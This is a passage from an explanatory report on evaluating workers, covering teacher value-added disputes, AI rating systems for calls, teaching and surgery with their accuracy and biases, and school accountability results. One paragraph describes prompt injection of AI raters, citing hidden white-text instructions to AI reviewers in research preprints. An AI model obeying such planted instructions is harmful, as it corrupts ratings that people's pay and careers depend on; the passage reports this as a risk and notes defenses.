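Chetty and colleagues used staff changes instead of a lottery to test value-added scores. They had 18 million test scores from about 2.5 million New York City children between 1989 and 2009, and they matched about 90 percent of the records to federal tax data. Suppose a teacher with a high value-added score leaves the fourth grade of one school. If the score measures her teaching, the next group of fourth graders at that school should do worse, by an amount the researchers can calculate in advance. Families rarely move because one teacher has left, so the two groups of students should be similar.

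"Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I" defines forecast bias as the share of a predicted difference that does not appear. If teachers' scores predict that two groups of students will end up 0.10 standard deviations apart on tests and they end up 0.08 apart, forecast bias is 20 percent. To keep chance variation in a group's results from influencing the prediction, the paper calculates each teacher's score without data from the two years it compares.

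When a teacher from the top 5 percent arrived, average gains in that grade and subject rose by 0.035 standard deviations, against a prediction of 0.042, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all staff changes, scores changed by 0.974 for every 1 predicted, a forecast bias of 2.6 percent, and the data ruled out a bias above 9.1 percent. In middle schools, where students have different teachers for mathematics and English, the arrival of a better mathematics teacher had no detectable effect on English scores, as one would expect if only the mathematics teaching had changed.

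Chetty and colleagues also found that a model controlling only for a student's own earlier scores had an estimated bias of about 5 percent, while models without earlier scores had a bias above 40 percent. If a district ranked teachers by raw results, the ranking would therefore mostly reflect differences among their students.

### Rothstein's replication and the reply

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis on North Carolina records and got almost the same main result, 1.030 for every 1 predicted. He then applied his earlier test to the new method, checking whether the arrival of better-rated teachers also went with higher scores in the year before students met them. The relationship should have been zero, but it was 0.144 for every 1 predicted. Other researchers found the same pattern in New York and Los Angeles.

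Better teachers seemed to be arriving just as better-prepared students did, which would make the teachers' scores look more accurate than they were. When Rothstein looked at students' gains instead of their final scores, the figure fell to 0.889. He also objected that Chetty and colleagues had left out some classrooms. About 16 percent of the New York records had no usable teacher score, often because the teacher had taught for only a year or two. When he included such classrooms and counted their teachers as average, the figure was around 0.85.

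In a reply in the same journal issue, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argued that Rothstein's test indicates a problem even when there is none, because past test scores go into the teachers' ratings. For example, if a teacher follows her students from fourth to fifth grade, her rating is based partly on the same fourth-grade scores that the test checks. When they dropped teachers who had taught the same children the year before, the test's estimate for New York fell from 0.171 to 0.052, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the main result did not change significantly.

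They pointed out that teachers with no score are rarely exactly average, and that treating them as average in the missing classrooms makes the prediction less accurate and lowers the estimate.

| Students' scores moved by this much for every 1 predicted | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.974, leaving out classrooms without a teacher score | New York City | Chetty and colleagues |
| 0.877, counting unscored teachers as average | New York City | Chetty and colleagues |
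| 0.990, only in grades where every teacher had a score | New York City | Chetty and colleagues |
| 1.030, leaving out classrooms without a teacher score | North Carolina | Rothstein |
| 0.889, using gains instead of final scores | North Carolina | Rothstein |
| about 0.85, Rothstein's preferred estimate | North Carolina | Rothstein |

The third row is strong evidence for Chetty and colleagues on the missing data, because nobody had to guess in those grades. Rothstein considered such estimates too imprecise to settle the matter, but their standard error was about four percentage points. Chetty and colleagues calculated that this was precise enough to reject his lower figures. Rothstein has a better answer on the other point. In North Carolina, teacher changes also coincided with changes in students' poverty and ethnicity, which aren't used to calculate teacher ratings. Chetty and colleagues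 found no such pattern with parents' income in New York, so the two places may differ.

Researchers on both sides were also involved in lawsuits. A law firm had retained Chetty as an expert witness in *Vergara v. California*, a case about teacher effectiveness, and Rothstein testified for the defense. Rothstein had also refereed the original papers. The Houston school district later retained Friedman when its teachers' union sued. Each side reproduced the other's main calculations, so the dispute is about how to interpret them, and readers can check most of the reasoning themselves.

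### What the two sides still disagree about

By the end of the exchange, the estimates were close. According to Chetty and colleagues, even the least favorable one implied that at least 86 percent of the differences in teachers' scores reflected real effects on achievement. They thought the difference between 86 and 96 percent did not matter for deciding whether evaluating teachers this way could benefit students.

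That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the average gain from keeping high-scoring teachers. But a teacher facing dismissal wants to know how far her own score is from the truth. Averages can be accurate even when some teachers are consistently overrated and others underrated, because the errors cancel out. Chetty and colleagues call this teacher-level bias. They acknowledge that their method does not measure it and that it could be larger than Rothstein suggests.

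Rothstein estimated it by assuming that each teacher's long-run score is her true effect v plus a lasting error u from the kind of students she gets, and that u is unrelated to v. The figure in the table is then var(v) / (var(v) + var(u)). If it is 0.85, the variance of u is about 18 percent of the variance of v. In the invented example, the lasting error would have a standard deviation of 0.06, and more years of data would not remove it.

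Under those assumptions, Rothstein calculated that more than a quarter of the teachers in the bottom tenth by score would not truly belong there, even if luck had no effect on scores. With three years of ordinarily noisy data, nearly half would not. But his result depends heavily on the assumption about u. If good teachers tend to get students who lower their scores, the 18 percent figure understates the errors.

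The two sides also disagree about teachers' effects on students' adult lives. In a companion paper, Chetty and colleagues reported that students whose teacher scored one standard deviation higher were 0.82 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20 and earned about $350 more a year at 28. The staff-change method gave a similar figure for college, 0.86 points, but was too imprecise to estimate the effect on earnings. The earnings result, which is much better known, therefore relies on statistical controls for family background. Chetty and colleagues described the assumption behind those controls as very strong.

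Rothstein had no earnings data for North Carolina, so he looked at high school graduation, grades and plans for college. Once he adjusted for the students' characteristics, the estimated effects shrank by a third or more, and with the staff-change method none was distinguishable from zero. Chetty and colleagues replied that his sample was too small for that method. His results were consistent with anything from no effect to effects larger than those in New York. On this evidence, teachers with high scores probably improve some later outcomes, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

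### The statisticians' warning

Professional bodies were more cautious about value-added models than the researchers who built them. The American Statistical Association published its *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* in 2014, when many states were already using the scores in decisions about pay, tenure and dismissal. According to NCTQ's summary, the association warned that the models measure correlation, may not predict students' long-term outcomes, and are risky to use for high-stakes decisions. The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015) also warned about the models' scientific and technical limits.

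The most quoted line in the statistical association's statement was its estimate that teachers account for between 1 and 14 percent of the variation in results. Opponents of the scores were wrong to conclude from this that teachers hardly matter. In the invented example, teachers account for only about 2 percent of the variation in test scores (0.15 squared is 0.0225). Yet a student whose teacher is one standard deviation above average ends the year 0.30 standard deviations ahead of a similar student whose teacher is one standard deviation below, which is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 62nd. The small percentage is better read as a warning that any one teacher's contribution is hard to measure, because so much else affects scores.

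The warning that value-added scores may show only correlation was weaker, at least as a general objection. The studies that used lotteries and staff changes tested whether the scores reflect teachers' effects on their students, and the results suggest that most of the difference in scores between teachers does.

### Accuracy before and after a score counts

This evidence does not show whether value-added measures teachers as well when their pay or jobs depend on it. The New York scores come from 1989 to 2009, when the city did not base an individual teacher's pay or dismissal on value-added. Chetty and colleagues noted in a footnote that high stakes could make the scores less informative by changing how teachers behave. In a comment on the statistical association's statement, the Shanker Institute called the effect of high-stakes use on behavior perhaps the most important unanswered question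 about value-added.

The staff-change studies compare different teachers, and show that students learn more, as tests measure it, with teacher Smith than with teacher Jones. A bonus or a threat of dismissal is meant to change what Jones does, and she may raise her score in ways Smith never used. George Baker draws this distinction between identifying good workers and giving them a good incentive.

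The formula also lets one teacher's gaming lower another's score. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher drills students on the test's format and raises their scores by 0.20, but the students learn nothing that lasts. With b at 0.7, the formula predicts scores 0.14 too high for those students the next year, and the fifth-grade teacher who inherits the class loses 0.14. That is almost a full standard deviation of teacher quality, enough to make an average teacher look weak. If every teacher drilled equally, the rankings would barely change, so gaming distorts them most when only some teachers do it.

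Teachers and principals can also influence which students are in a class. Rothstein warned that biased scores would give teachers a reason to seek some students and avoid others. A patient teacher who used to accept the most difficult children might start refusing them, and those children would lose the teacher best suited to them.

Repeating the staff-change test in a high-stakes district would not show whether value-added scores reflect learning beyond the test. A teacher who is very good at drilling can move to another school and drill there, and scores at the new school will rise by the predicted amount. Forecast bias would be close to zero even if the students had learned little else. To detect this, researchers need to give the same students a different test that has no stakes for teachers, or see how the students do later in life.

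## AI ratings: how they are made and how accurate they are

Unlike a value-added score, an AI rating starts from a record of the work itself, such as the recording of a phone call or a written report. People make choices at each of the several steps that turn this record into a rating, and many of those people never meet the employee.

### From a phone call to a bonus

Call centers are a convenient example because they already record their calls. The employer decides what to capture, and work outside the recording gets no credit. An agent who spends ten minutes helping a new colleague at the next desk is recorded only as having taken fewer calls.

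Speech-recognition software, which the vendor usually chooses, then turns the sound into text. The transcript omits tone of voice, and the software may mishear some accents more often than others. If it garbles the legal notice an agent must read aloud, the scoring model will find no notice and mark the agent down.

Older systems score the call transcript with a classifier, a model that learns from calls supervisors have already graded. It reproduces those supervisors' habits, including their prejudices. Newer systems prompt a language model with a rubric, or list of criteria. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a typical one, in which the model answers yes or no to questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" and then writes coaching notes. If the employer picks the questions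 and the vendor picks the model, a model update can make the grading stricter without anyone at the call center deciding that it should be.

Prompt design also affects AI ratings. During testing for *When an AI Judges Your Work*, ChatGPT sometimes gave a caption the same grade and justification on several criteria when it graded all three at once, so the researchers switched to a separate prompt for each criterion. Splitting up the criteria does not work best for every model. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026), models scored therapy sessions on 60 items. A small model agreed best with experts when it scored six items at a time and extracted evidence first, while a larger one did best with all 60 together.

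*Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026) tested whether showing a model examples scored by experts improves its ratings on an assessment that clinicians use to diagnose autism. Agreement with the clinicians stayed low, and the model did at least as well when it simply read the whole transcript and scored it. Calibrating the finished scores as a batch helped much more.

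Somebody also has to decide how much each answer counts. A rubric might give 5 points for the greeting and 40 for solving the problem, or the other way around. The software averages the call scores over a month, and a rule sets the bonus based on that average. If the bonus starts at 80 points, an agent who averages 79.8 gets no bonus and one who averages 80.2 does, although a few easy customers could account for the difference.

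AI ratings are appealing because they are cheap. Grading everything in the caption experiment took a day of programming and cost $11.67 in AI fees. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each on the same grading, at a total cost of $6,480.

Many managers skip most of these steps and paste their notes into a chatbot. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, 33 percent of whom had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41 percent. Nobody tests these private chats for accuracy, and the employee may never learn of them.

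### Five calls or six hundred

Suppose a call-center agent takes 600 calls a month. Scores on a 100-point scale vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 12, because some customers are furious and others only want an address. A supervisor who listens to five calls gets an average with a standard error of 12/√5, or 5.4 points. If the agent's true average is 80, the supervisor's average will fall below 75 or above 85 in about one month out of three. Scoring all 600 calls cuts the standard error to 12/√600, or 0.5 points.

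Suppose the transcription software handles the agent's accent badly, which lowers the score of every call by 3 points. The table is for a supervisor without this bias.

| | Supervisor, 5 calls a month | Software, 600 calls a month |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error in one month | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Constant penalty for the accent | 0 | 3 |
| Typical total error in one month | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Typical total error, averaged over a year | 1.5 | 3.0 |
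| Chance of ranking below an equally good colleague without the accent | 50% | over 99.9% |

The software is more accurate than the supervisor over a single month, even for the agent it penalizes. But the supervisor's ratings are too high in some months and too low in others, so the errors partly cancel out, and after four months the supervisor's average is more accurate. The software's error is always in the same direction. If the company pays a monthly bonus to whichever of two equally good agents ranks higher in the software's ratings, the one with the accent will almost never get it.

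To detect a penalty for an accent, the company needs people to score some of the same calls, because having the software score more calls will not reveal it. If the difference between the human and software scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across calls, 200 calls from agents with the accent and 200 from agents without it would show a 3-point penalty fairly clearly.

### How closely AI agrees with experts

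Researchers usually test an AI rater by having experts score the same work. Simple agreement can be misleading. If two supervisors each answer yes to 80 percent of the questions, they will agree 68 percent of the time by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those supervisors agree on 84 percent of answers, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

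Several studies from 2026 compare AI ratings with experts' ratings, and experts' ratings with one another. Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *I Code or AI Code*, had GPT-5 rate transcripts of lessons in Hong Kong kindergartens. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) covers conversations that test conflict resolution and project management, and *InterviewPlayground* (2026) covers the conduct of research interviews. The figures are kappas or Krippendorff's alphas, a closely related measure.

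| Work | AI with experts | Experts with each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten teaching, 71 transcripts | 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.86 | Fong and colleagues |
| Therapy, 30 sessions | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.71 | Pillai and colleagues |
| Conflict resolution and project management | about the same as the experts | 0.45 to 0.64 | *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* |
| Interviews: leading questions | 0.70 | 0.68 | *InterviewPlayground* |
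| Interviews: unclear questions | 0.60 | 0.62 | *InterviewPlayground* |

The interview comparison slightly favors the AI because the researchers compared it with the median of three people's ratings, which varies less than any one person's. In the therapy study, which compared the AI with one supervisor at a time, a clear gap remained. Pillai and colleagues used small models that a clinic can run on its own computers to protect patients' privacy, so larger models might do better. But they chose the best set-ups using the same 30 sessions, which probably makes the scores slightly too high. They warn against using the ratings in performance reviews without human review.

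The kindergarten kappa is probably misleading because it seems to pool ten aspects of teaching. GPT-5 and the human raters largely agreed about which aspects score high in any classroom, as nearly every teacher did well on avoiding hostility and badly on developing concepts. When lessons were compared with one another, the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the human ratings was 0.41 for emotional support, 0.20 for instructional support and 0.12 for classroom organization, and only the 0.41 was distinguishable from zero. The kappas between human raters may have the same flaw.

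GPT-5 also rated emotional support 0.8 points lower than people did on a seven-point scale. If a school switched from human to AI raters without adjusting the scale, its teachers' emotional support scores would drop even if their teaching had not changed. The test conditions were favorable, because people had typed the transcripts and the researchers had left out 83 percent of the videos to get clear speech and, where possible, a single teacher.

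*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) compared AI ratings of teaching with how much students learned. Sixteen models rated transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons from a study of about 350 teachers in four American districts. The study also had expert ratings and value-added scores, which estimate how much each teacher contributed to students' learning. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, and their ratings were poorly, and often negatively, related to value-added. Noise in the value-added scores would weaken any relationship, but it cannot explain why the models made the same mistakes. Combining the models' votes made the mismatch with student learning worse. Differences in model and prompt accounted for only about 15 percent of the error. For this kind of work, then, an employer gains little by using a second model to check the first.

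Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 18 models on 3,000 transcripts of real customer calls. The models' answers matched the human answers between 66 and 94 percent of the time. Half of the correct answers were yes, so these figures correspond to kappas of 0.32 and 0.88. The researchers did the work at Observe.AI, which sells call scoring, though the results do little to promote it.

Even a model that is 94 percent accurate can fail many calls that should have passed. Suppose agents greet the customer properly on 95 calls out of 100. A model that is right 94 percent of the time will, on average, catch 4.7 of the 5 bad calls and wrongly fail 5.7 of the 95 good ones, so more than half of the failures it reports will be wrong.

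In surgery, it is less clear how reliable expert ratings are. The two trained surgeons who scored robotic operations for *SurgFusion-Net* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.76, but the true figure could lie between 0.37 and 0.91. *RAUL* (2026) cites earlier work in which reviewers could not reliably tell expert surgeons from less skilled ones in video of ureteroscopy, a procedure that uses a thin scope inside the urinary tract. A model trained on such scores also learns their errors. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* found 37 studies of AI for surgical skill and training. Only about 15 percent of them used real operations, and three tested the system at several hospitals or on outside data.

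How closely AI ratings of written work agree with human ratings varies widely. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 1,423 research articles. Their intraclass correlation with human raters, which is interpreted much like kappa, ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 depending on what they were rating. Agreement was generally lowest for sampling, evidence of validity and data analysis, arguably the parts that matter most. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), which pooled studies from 2022 to August 2025, also found that agreement depends heavily on context. An employer therefore cannot assume that a model that grades essays well will grade its engineers' reports well.

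### Errors that hit some people harder

To look for bias in call scoring, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues changed one detail of a transcript and scored it again. Across the 18 models, changing the agent's name and pronouns to signal a different gender reversed an average of 6.8 percent of the yes-or-no verdicts. Changing the name to suggest another ethnicity and adding cues such as a few words of Spanish reversed 9.7 percent. Some of these reversals were random, since about 3.8 percent of verdicts changed when the researchers rescored an unaltered transcript. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

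The agent's history had the largest effect. When the researchers attached an old coaching note, such as "needs more empathy," 16.4 percent of verdicts changed. An employer that feeds past reviews into the system may keep criticizing an agent for a fault she has already corrected.

These percentages include changes in both directions. Random reversals mostly cancel out over 600 calls, so only a consistent bias against one group would have an effect like the 3-point accent penalty. The reversal rate does not show how large any such bias is.

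In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (2023), Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues measured how often an AI system that labeled clips of robotic surgery as high or low skill was wrong when it gave a low-skill label. On needle driving at the University of Southern California (USC), where the system had been trained, it scored a high-skill clip above a low-skill one about 82 percent of the time. At a Houston hospital, 43 percent of its low-skill labels for less experienced surgeons were wrong, compared with 20 percent for surgeons with over 100 robotic operations. At USC the difference was reversed, with 25 percent wrong for the experienced surgeons and 15 percent for the less experienced ones.

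The system also wrongly downgraded needle handling more often when the patient's prostate was small, which surgeons can't control. Training it on which video frames human experts considered important reduced these errors in most tests. A hospital that checked the system only at USC, or only on one skill, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which surgeons it disadvantaged.

### What sways a language model

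According to *Testing the Testers* (2025), a summary of research on language models as judges, early models preferred longer answers regardless of quality, chose the first of two answers up to 75 percent of the time, and favored their own writing by 10 to 25 percent. GPT-4 nevertheless agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The preference for the first answer matters little when a system scores one call at a time.

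Newer models' ratings still depend on how the prompt is worded. In *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters on interview answers was 0.74 with the original prompts and 0.71 and 0.67 with two reworded versions. The loss of accuracy is modest, but when a company edits its rubric, some people's scores may change for that reason alone.

AI raters also still prefer AI writing. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that a language model rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and AI-written feedback higher. If the same holds for reports at work, employees who write their own will be at a disadvantage to colleagues who have AI write theirs.

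How well an AI judge agrees with human raters might also depend on which AI tool people used to produce the work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.48 with human scores for work people produced with Claude models, but at only 0.18 for work produced with GPT models. The reported p-values imply only about 27 submissions in each group, so this gap could easily be chance.

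Models can rate work too high as well as too low. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models graded one another's assessments of the risk posed by merchants, and scored them 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment-industry experts did. Hiding which model had written each assessment barely changed the gap. An employer can test its own system for many such biases by altering some documents and scoring them again. For example, it can pad a few reports with empty sentences to see whether the system still rewards length.

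People can also deliberately write text to influence an AI's rating. A language model receives the rubric and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction planted in the document. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding messages to AI reviewers in 17 research preprints, hidden in white text or tiny type. Some asked for only a positive review. Developers train newer models to resist such instructions, and an employer can remove hidden text before scoring.

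False statements in a transcript can be hard to filter out. If a customer service agent ends every call with "I'm glad we could fix that for you," a model may take this as evidence that the problem was fixed, even when it wasn't.

### How human appraisers compare

People are not very good raters either. In 1996, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt pooled earlier studies of supervisors' ratings and found an average reliability of 0.52 between two supervisors rating the same employee. A standard scale for rating therapists had a reliability of 0.59 in its original study, according to *TherapyGym* (2026). Human raters also bunch their scores. They gave 63 of the 71 kindergarten lessons the top mark for avoiding hostility, much as the districts in *The Widget Effect* rated nearly every teacher satisfactory. In call centers, human reviewers typically check less than 5 percent of calls.

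An AI rater that only matches human raters meets a low standard. Agreement of around 0.5 is too weak to decide one person's pay, whether the score came from a supervisor or from software.

Human raters have the advantage of making different mistakes from one another. Two supervisors' combined ratings are more reliable than one supervisor's, and a call center agent whose supervisor dislikes her accent may get a fairer supervisor next year. But if a vendor sells a hundred call centers the same model and it penalizes her accent, she will face that penalty at every one of them.

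## What happened in American schools when scores carried consequences

Scores have carried consequences for American teachers for longer than for most professionals. In the 1990s, cities and states began to reward or punish whole schools for their students' test scores, and after 2009 they extended this to individual teachers. The rules started in different years and often had sharp cutoffs, which created many natural experiments.

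### Chicago puts its schools on probation

In 1996 Chicago attached consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam that its schools had given for years. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached national norms in reading, and the district could replace the staff if scores did not improve. Students in third, sixth and eighth grade who scored below a minimum had to attend summer school, and they repeated the year if they failed again. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 students went on probation. The district replaced almost nobody at first, but staff at these schools reported being extremely worried about their jobs.

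Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, predicted Chicago students' scores each year from their backgrounds, their earlier results and the trend before 1996. By 2000, students were scoring about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 above it in reading. The mathematics gain would move a median student to about the 62nd percentile. Jacob also compared Chicago with Midwestern cities that had no similar policy, such as Milwaukee and St. Louis. Scores in Chicago and the other cities moved together until 1996, then diverged by about as much as the predictions implied. Low-achieving schools, which were most at risk of probation, gained most.

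The policy was also fairly cheap. Jacob estimated its cost at $447 per student a year, over half of it to provide an extra year of school for children who repeated a grade. In a Tennessee experiment, cutting classes from 22 students to 15 raised scores by about 0.20 standard deviations and cost roughly $3,500 per student a year.

Chicago's children also took a state exam that had no consequences under the city's policy. Their scores on it kept rising, as they had since the early 1990s, but did not jump after 1996. Once Jacob allowed for the earlier trend, the policy seemed to have slightly lowered state scores. Children who had become better at mathematics in general should have improved on both exams.

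Individual questions on the Iowa test help explain the difference. Jacob compared students who answered the same questions before and after the policy. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on arithmetic and number concepts, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, interpreting data and word problems. Teachers seem to have concentrated on skills that were common on the test and easy to teach.

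In reading, scores rose about equally on all types of question, but they rose by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the exam and only 3.6 on the first. Jacob's explanation is that students who used to give up partway through now kept working, which raises scores without improving their reading.

### Tests with no stakes

Researchers call a second exam that covers the same subject but has no consequences for teachers an audit test. If scores rise much faster on the exam that counts than on the audit test, part of the rise is probably score inflation, meaning that scores rose more than students' knowledge did.

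In 1991 Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues described a large district that had switched to a different commercial test. Third graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year on the new test, then returned to the old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes. Students scored about half a school year lower on it than on the new test, which their teachers had been preparing them for.

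Whole states showed the same pattern. Jacob's Education Next article *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that Kentucky and Texas made much larger gains on their own exams than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students with no consequences for their teachers. Jacob later found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different exams, as reported in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*.

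Researchers disagree about how much score inflation matters. Koretz has written that a higher score "is of no interest" unless it shows that students have mastered the wider subject. Jacob replied in the Education Next article that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something worth knowing, whether or not the skill shows up on another test.

Jacob also doubted that Chicago's state exam was a reliable check on Iowa test scores. The state exam had more word problems, and before 1996 it had arguably been the more important of the two because newspapers printed its results every year. Students may have tried less hard on it once it mattered less, in which case the comparison overstates the score inflation.

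Many states already tied consequences for schools to test scores before No Child Left Behind passed in 2002, so the law changed less for them. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared NAEP trends in those states with trends in states that had no such system. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved, mainly among low achievers, but fourth-grade reading did not.

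This is the best evidence that consequences for schools can produce real learning, because no teacher had a reason to drill students for NAEP. It depends on the assumption that the two groups of states would otherwise have continued their earlier trends.

### Which children got the attention

In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) compared Chicago fifth graders before and after No Child Left Behind attached consequences to the state exam. The law judged schools by how many students passed and, as the theory of pass marks predicts, students in the middle of the range improved. The weakest students did no better than before, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. They found related results for sixth graders after Chicago's own 1996 reform.

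Jacob's study of the 1996 reform also found that students between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below them. But the differences between schools were much larger than those between students in the same school. This suggests that the response came more from schoolwide changes, such as a new timetable, than from teachers picking out individual children.

Schools also changed who took the test. Chicago left the scores of many special education students out of its official results. By 1998 the share of students in special education was 14 to 24 percent higher, depending on the grade, than expected from earlier trends, with most of the increase in the lowest-achieving schools. Those schools raised special education placements among weak sixth graders by half, while the highest-achieving schools did not raise them. Some of these children may have needed help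 they had not been getting.

More children also repeated a grade before reaching one where scores carried consequences. In 1997 the proportion repeating second grade doubled from about 2.5 percent. In fourth, fifth and seventh grade, it rose by 150 to 200 percent from a little over 1 percent. These children got an extra year to prepare for the exam. Researchers have not settled whether repeating a year helps or harms a child in the long run.

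Scores in science and social studies carried no consequences under the Chicago policy. They still rose, but only a quarter to half as much as scores in reading and mathematics. The two-task model of a teacher's effort allows untested work to disappear entirely, which did not happen in Chicago. One possible reason is that a child who reads better also does better in social studies.

### Teachers who changed the answers

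In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt searched for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago students' answers in grades three to seven. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since children who had really learned the material would have kept most of it. They also looked for odd patterns of answers, such as a block of identical answers from half the class, or students who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. The two signs rarely appear together in honest classrooms. From the number of classes showing both, they estimated that cheating took place in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms a year, depending on where they set the cutoffs.

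In 2002 the district let the researchers check the method by retesting selected classes a few weeks after the regular exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous year, in points on the test's scale. The citywide average gain in reading was 14.3 points.

| Type of classroom | Gain on the regular test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
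| Suspicious answers without large gains (reading) | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, classes in the first row lost more than half their gain, while classes with large gains and normal answers kept theirs. Teachers in the second row may have been hiding poor results, because the retest showed that their students had gained only about half as much as the city average. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) reports that 117 classrooms were retested and that the district was investigating 29 cases.

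In a simulation where somebody had corrected six answers for half the students in a class, the method caught fewer than 60 percent of cases. It wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of simulated classes whose students had really learned enough to answer six more questions.

Cheating rose after 1996 in classes with weak students and stayed flat elsewhere. The probation rule made a class one standard deviation below average about 0.4 percentage points more likely to cheat on a given test, and the rule on repeating grades made it about 0.65 points more likely. The overall rate was only 1.1 percent per test. Cheating was about 50 percent more likely when teachers supervised their own students' exam, and 65 percent less likely in classes that mixed two grades and so took two different exams.

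Even so, cheating explains very little of Chicago's overall improvement, because few classrooms were involved. Jacob and Levitt point out that ordinary exam security would prevent most cheating of this kind. Shifts in teachers' effort are harder to stop, because a teacher who spends more time on fractions breaks no rule.

### Washington's cutoffs

The probation rule threatened whole schools, while IMPACT, which Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009, rated individual teachers. Scores ran from 100 to 400 and combined observations by the principal and visiting expert teachers with other measures, including value-added for the minority of teachers in tested grades and subjects. The district immediately dismissed teachers in the lowest category, and dismissed those in the next category, "minimally effective," if they stayed there for a second year. Teachers in the top category could earn bonuses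 of up to $25,000, and a second top rating could bring a permanent raise.

Dee and the economist James Wyckoff (2015) compared teachers just above and just below the cutoffs. A teacher who scored 249 and one who scored 251 are almost equally good, but only the first risked dismissal the next year. That threat raised the share of teachers who chose to leave by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than 50 percent. Those who stayed raised their next IMPACT score by 0.27 standard deviations. At the upper cutoff, the prospect of a permanent raise improved scores by 0.24 standard deviations.

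These estimates are unusually strong causal evidence, but they apply only to teachers near a cutoff. They also measure improvement by the IMPACT score itself, which teachers had a reason to raise. Teachers may have become better at teaching, or better at giving the lessons observers wanted to see.

Melinda Adnot and colleagues (2016) found that when low-rated teachers left Washington schools, student achievement in the affected grades rose by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading, because their replacements were better. The students' tests also counted toward some teachers' ratings, so score inflation could explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the new teachers had no more reason to inflate scores than the teachers they replaced.

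Bleiberg and colleagues consider Washington the strongest case for evaluation with consequences, and attribute its gains to both better work and better staff. They also note that its system was unusual in having expert observers, large bonuses and real dismissals.

### Dallas changes the salary schedule

In 2015 Dallas stopped paying teachers by experience and degrees and tied their salaries to ratings that combined supervisors' observations, student test results and student surveys. The district also set target shares for each rating, a forced distribution, so principals could not give nearly everyone the top rating.

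Eric Hanushek, Steven Rivkin and colleagues (2023) compared Dallas with a weighted mix of other Texas districts whose scores had followed the same path before the reform. Mathematics scores in Dallas rose from 0.28 standard deviations below the state average in 2015 to 0.08 below in 2019, while the comparison districts stayed at about 0.3 below. Reading improved by about half as much. These scores came from the same state exam that the ratings used. Dallas could also have improved for other reasons, such as the new evaluation system for principals introduced in 2013.

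Dallas also used the ratings to offer highly rated teachers extra pay to work in its lowest-achieving schools. Scores in those schools rose almost to the district average. When the district withdrew most of the extra pay, many of these teachers left and scores fell again, which suggests that much of the gain came from moving teachers between schools.

### Los Angeles publishes the names

In August 2010 the Los Angeles Times calculated value-added scores for about 6,000 elementary school teachers and published them with the teachers' names. The district had not tied pay or dismissal to these scores, so publication was the only consequence.

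Nolan Pope (2019) found that after the ratings were published, students of low-rated teachers did better than their teachers' earlier records predicted, while results for high-rated teachers changed little. Low scores partly reflect bad luck and tend to improve the next year, so the finding depends on how well Pope separated that improvement from the effect of publication. Scott Imberman and Michael Lovenheim (2016) found that house prices near highly rated schools did not change, which suggests that home buyers either already knew which schools were good or did not trust the ratings.

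### The whole country tries it

The national campaign was less careful. According to the Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire*, the new state systems generally rated teachers on a scale of three to five levels instead of pass or fail, and combined several measures. Thirteen states started theirs in 2014 alone.

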